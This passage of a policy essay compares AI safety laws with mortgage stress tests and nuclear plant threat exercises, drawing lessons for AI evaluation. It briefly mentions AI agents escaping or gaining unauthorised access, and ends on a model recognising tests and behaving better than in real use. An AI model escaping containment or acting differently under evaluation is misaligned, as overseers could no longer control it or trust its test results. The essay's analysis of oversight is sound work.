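New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gets information to the state sooner, but only about incidents the law covers.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which California dropped from its own bill. Audits could make a company's promises more reliable, but an auditor who checks only compliance would not widen the scope of those promises.

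### Legal certainty and slow revision

With a closed definition, developers know what the law requires of them. Training a large model takes months and a lot of money, and it would be unfair to fine a company for failing to assess a danger that nobody had named. SB 53 reflects this concern by requiring the Department of Technology, when it makes its recommendations, to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will apply to them. A fixed list also stops a company from dropping an inconvenient risk.

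But SB 53's precise numbers don't give developers full certainty, because its duties add to those under other laws. A developer can comply fully and still be sued for public nuisance. A court then decides after the event whether the testing was too dangerous, and the developer has no list of risks or thresholds to guide it beforehand. A wider definition of reportable incidents would not have ruled out California's case against OpenAI, but it might have alerted the state to the earlier escapes before July.

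California's law uses much the same threshold to decide which dangers justify a detailed safety framework and which accidents a company must report. A high threshold makes sense for frameworks but less sense for reporting, since a report takes little work and small accidents can warn of large ones. The legislature could require companies to report any serious unauthorised access by an AI agent, whether or not anyone is hurt, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. It could also add the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a reportable incident to the department's annual review.

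The European arrangement is better designed for risks that nobody has listed yet. Companies must always assess four listed risks and keep looking for others between revisions of the Code. The arrangement's main weakness is that a company can drop a candidate risk without explaining why. The AI Office could deal with much of this by asking each signatory for its full list of candidates and its reasons for rejecting any of them. It could then compare the lists and start with questions about disagreements, such as a risk that one company treated as systemic and four others rejected.

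## Mortgage stress tests and nuclear security: two older test regimes

The EU's Code and California's SB 53 are too new to show what happens when a legally fixed list of dangers goes years without revision. Two American test regimes have longer records. From 2002 to 2008 a federal regulator tested whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, could survive a housing slump. Both passed every quarter before the government had to rescue them. Since 1991 another regulator has staged mock attacks on nuclear power plants, using attackers whose numbers and weapons it limits in advance.

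### A stress test written into law

A stress test estimates how much a financial firm would lose in bad conditions, and therefore how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) it needs. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) and told it to build such a test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the main part of the test to find out why it gave no warning before the two firms failed in 2008.

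Congress required each firm to stay solvent through ten bad years, and the Act set formulas for how far interest rates would rise or fall. For mortgage losses, OFHEO had to find the worst record among loans made over at least two years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. In the test, house prices across the country followed the path they had taken from 1984 to 1993 in the West South Central census region, which contains Texas and all of those states except Mississippi.

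OFHEO supplied the rest by regulation. Its statistical model predicted defaults from features such as a loan's age and its size relative to the price of the house. OFHEO calculated the weight of each feature from loans made between 1979 and 1997. The test took effect in 2002, and OFHEO never recalculated the weights.

Mortgages changed in the meantime. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. The model also left out credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income. Loans with little or no documentation made up almost none of the firms' recorded new loans until 2002 and about 10% in 2003, although better record-keeping may explain part of that increase.

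### What the test showed before the rescue

On their reported figures, both firms met the standard in all 24 quarters. In 2002 three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, had written in a series called Fannie Mae Papers that the risk of insolvency for a firm that met the standard was "effectively zero". At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, OFHEO's test still showed that both firms had far more capital than they needed. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into the rescue.

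Frame and colleagues ran three versions of the model under OFHEO's own slump scenario, using 30-year fixed-rate loans, which made up about three-quarters of the firms' business. They added up the expected losses on defaults over ten years, subtracted the fees the firms earned for guaranteeing loans, and converted the result to present value. The law already required capital of 45 basis points (0.45%) against guaranteed loans, so the test raised the requirement only when the predicted loss exceeded that amount.

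| Model | Predicted loss first exceeds 45 basis points | Predicted loss at the time of the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 51 basis points |
| Same variables, parameters updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 170 basis points |
| Updated, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | About 370 basis points |

The original model predicted a loss of $510 on $100,000 of mortgages, and the updated one predicted $1,700. Until the start of 2008, the original model had predicted no loss, because the fees would more than cover the defaults.

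The extra variables were credit scores, documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. The local economic data improved the forecasts much more than credit scores and documentation, which made little difference even though lax lending was widely blamed for the crisis. A regulator that had added only the lending variables to the model might have improved its forecasts very little.

The largest figure in the table also benefits from hindsight, because Frame and colleagues chose the variables after the crash. The middle figure is harder to dismiss because it needed only routine recalculation with data available at the time. Even so, the updated model gave less than a year's warning, and forcing the firms to raise capital so quickly could have worsened the credit shortage.

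Updating the parameters would not have fixed the scenario. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by almost 18%. Its scenario also had prices rising for the first two and a half years, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. With the real price path and the extra variables, the predicted loss was 67 basis points in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. Frame and colleagues criticise the assumed rise, but they don't blame OFHEO for missing a national crash that surprised almost everyone.

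The test also covered only loans the firms already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so no test at the start of 2006 could have included them. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because predicting them would be speculative.

### Why OFHEO left the model alone

The 1992 Act required OFHEO to make the rule through notice and comment, publishing a draft and inviting responses before adopting it. The test also had to be public and specific enough for anyone with the data to apply. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be a "black box", because the firms needed to anticipate their capital requirements. OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter in the rule, so it had to amend the rule to change any number.

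Frame and colleagues put most weight on this duty to make the test reproducible and on the firms' political power. They regard notice and comment as a standard requirement, but count it among the direct costs of any change. They also call OFHEO "chronically underfunded", which they treat mainly as a sign of political weakness. Congress approved its budget every year, and the two firms spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. In response to OFHEO's investigation of Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget authorisation for 2005 withheld the money until its director was replaced.

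This is their interpretation of OFHEO's motives. Procedure cannot be the whole explanation, because OFHEO did issue technical amendments to the rule in December 2006. Technical amendments are presumably easier to pass than a change that costs powerful firms money, which makes the political explanation more convincing.

Publishing the whole model allowed outsiders to later rebuild the test and find its faults, but it also let the firms see which risks the test missed. Frame and colleagues think the test became a compliance exercise that gave the firms less reason to invest in their own risk management.

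### The attackers a nuclear plant must repel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every nuclear power plant to defend itself against a "design basis threat", an official description of possible attackers, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. The description has been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The public version is general, and the NRC keeps the details secret.

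The description determines how hard the test can be. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, explains that in a "force-on-force" inspection a trained team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The description limits how many attackers the team can have and which explosives, weapons and tactics it can use.

These exercises can find serious weaknesses. At one plant, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and may have reached their targets in two. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant passed a repeat inspection. But an exercise limited to the attackers in the description cannot show whether the guards would cope with a larger team. By 2006 the NRC had approved a harder exercise, though it was voluntary and open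 only to plants that had clearly won their first two exercises.

Even after September 2001, the description left out attacks from the air. The NRC's commissioners reasoned that private guards could not be expected to stop an aircraft and that doing so was mainly the federal government's job. Plants had to prepare to limit the damage instead. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it means passing the inspection is no evidence that a plant could withstand the kind of attack that prompted the revision.

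### What changed after the industry commented

NRC staff review the threat every six months, but by 2006 the NRC had revised the description only twice, both times after an attack. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. The second revision came in April 2003, 19 months after the September 2001 attacks, and plants had until October 2004 to comply. The NRC tightened some security rules sooner by issuing separate orders. It suspended the six-monthly reports while the staff responsible for them worked on the revision.

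The staff decided what to include by looking at which groups had used a weapon or tactic, where, how often and against what kind of target. They sent a draft to the nuclear industry, state governments and other federal agencies in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to several parts.

| Part of the threat | Industry's objection | Staff's final proposal | Commissioners' decision |
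|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, and some plants lacked the land for barriers | Reduced to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some cost too much to defend against, or suggested an enemy state | Several removed | Two more removed |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening employees |

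The Government Accountability Office found the process "generally logical and well defined", and the commissioners accepted the number of attackers the staff recommended. But it found that the staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that this "created the appearance" of a threat description based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis.

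The evidence doesn't prove that the industry dictated the result, and the staff kept the violent insider over the industry's objections. But the Department of Energy's threat description gives some reason for suspicion. It included several weapons that the NRC left out, although the department protects comparable sites and used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups.

The commissioners' changes are harder to assess. The staff had kept one weapon in the threat model despite the industry's objection, because terrorists had used it extensively since the 1970s. The commissioners removed it without giving a reason in their joint memorandum. One commissioner wrote that the weapon was typical of an "enemy of the United States". A 1967 rule, written with Cuba in mind, exempts plants from having to resist such enemies. Another commissioner accepted that the threat had grown but questioned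 whether private guards could reasonably be expected to meet it.

The Government Accountability Office agreed that the commissioners could consider cost and feasibility. It recommended that they use explicit criteria to do so, and that a separate office, rather than threat analysts, collect the industry's comments.

In its reply, the NRC rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". It argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgment too much, and that their votes and memoranda explained their decisions well enough. To save time after the attacks, it had consulted the industry while still analysing intelligence, but it had since gone back to finishing its proposals before consulting. A later Government Accountability Office record shows that the NRC partly adopted the recommendation on comments. Threat analysts must now give management an initial assessment before they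 deal with outside feedback, which another branch evaluates first.

The need for speed is a fair explanation for the overlap in 2003. The NRC's answer on criteria is weaker, because the commissioners gave different reasons for removing the same weapons. The NRC might reasonably decide that a weapon is a plausible threat but too expensive for a plant to defend against. If it recorded the decision in those terms, other agencies would know which danger they needed to deal with.

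### Twelve factors for revision

In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the description within 18 months, through a formal rule with public comment (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The NRC had to consider 12 factors, including the September 2001 attacks, suicide attacks and large coordinated teams. Two others were attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant and attacks on shipments of spent fuel (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

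The Act listed what the NRC had to consider, whereas SB 53 specifies the dangers themselves. The NRC still had discretion over what to include, and its commissioners decided by majority vote. The NRC's final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (March 2007), included coordinated groups and cyber threats, but it also wrote into regulation requirements similar to those plants had been subject to since the 2003 orders. The public could therefore comment only after the main changes had taken effect, and only on the general version.

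### Lighter inspections in 2026

In April 2026 the commissioners voted that the NRC would stop leading the mock attacks by 2028. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant owners will run the exercises and have some say in how the attack proceeds, while the NRC observes and chooses the target. The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate" and cut routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

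Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that plant owners know their buildings best and that dropping the labels would shift attention from winning to learning. This is a good argument for a training exercise, but as an inspection, the new format gives the tested party more influence over the test and makes it harder to compare results over time.

In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed broader changes to its security rules, following an executive order to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* quotes its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".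 The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defences. The comment period closed on 27 July.

The proposal's list of major provisions does not include a change to the design basis threat. Even if plants must still defend against the same attackers, the NRC will have less evidence that they can do so. Something similar could happen in AI if a company kept a risk on its list but spent less time testing for it.

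### What AI evaluators can borrow

The mortgage case suggests that a rule should require the numbers to be updated instead of specifying them. Congress could have required OFHEO to recalculate the parameters every year by a published method, so that it could use new data without a new rule. An AI law could also specify the harms to be assessed and require new test questions on a set schedule. Updating would not suit numbers such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological risk, which is useful because it stays fixed. OFHEO's old parameters needed updating because they were predictions that had become wrong.

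The nuclear case supports assessing what could happen separately from what a company can afford to prevent. An AI developer could publish its threat analysts' recommendations alongside the scope its leadership adopted, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If OpenAI had done this when it dropped persuasion from its framework, readers could have seen whether its advisory group agreed.

Evaluators should also sometimes test beyond the official threat. This is often easier for an AI developer, which can repeat a test with more agents or better tools, than for a nuclear plant, which needs people, equipment and safety precautions for every extra exercise. The developer still needs to isolate these tests securely, as the Hugging Face breach showed. OFHEO neglected future loans, and AI tests can have a similar gap because customers may connect a model to tools that did not exist when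 the developer tested it.

The mortgage method works poorly for rare catastrophes. Frame and colleagues could compare predicted defaults with a huge number of real loans, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems causing mass deaths. The method may work better for emotional reliance, because OpenAI can estimate how many users show signs of it and could check its tests against those figures. The nuclear regime is a closer match for catastrophic risks, because its analysts had very little intelligence about nuclear plants and had to reason from attacks on other targets. But they could look up the size of past vehicle bombs, which is a better guide to future attacks than past AI models are to what the next model will be able to do.

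AI also changes much faster. OFHEO's parameters had been in use for six years when the firms failed, whereas METR described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated a month after introducing it. An 18-month revision process might be adequate for a list of harms, but it would be far too slow for the tests.

An AI model can also be the thing under test and the source of the threat. In the exercises the Government Accountability Office observed, guards might have guessed when an attack would start, because it usually came soon after the agreed period began. The NRC could make guessing harder by varying the start time. A developer has no equally simple way to stop a capable model from recognising a test and behaving better than it would in real use.
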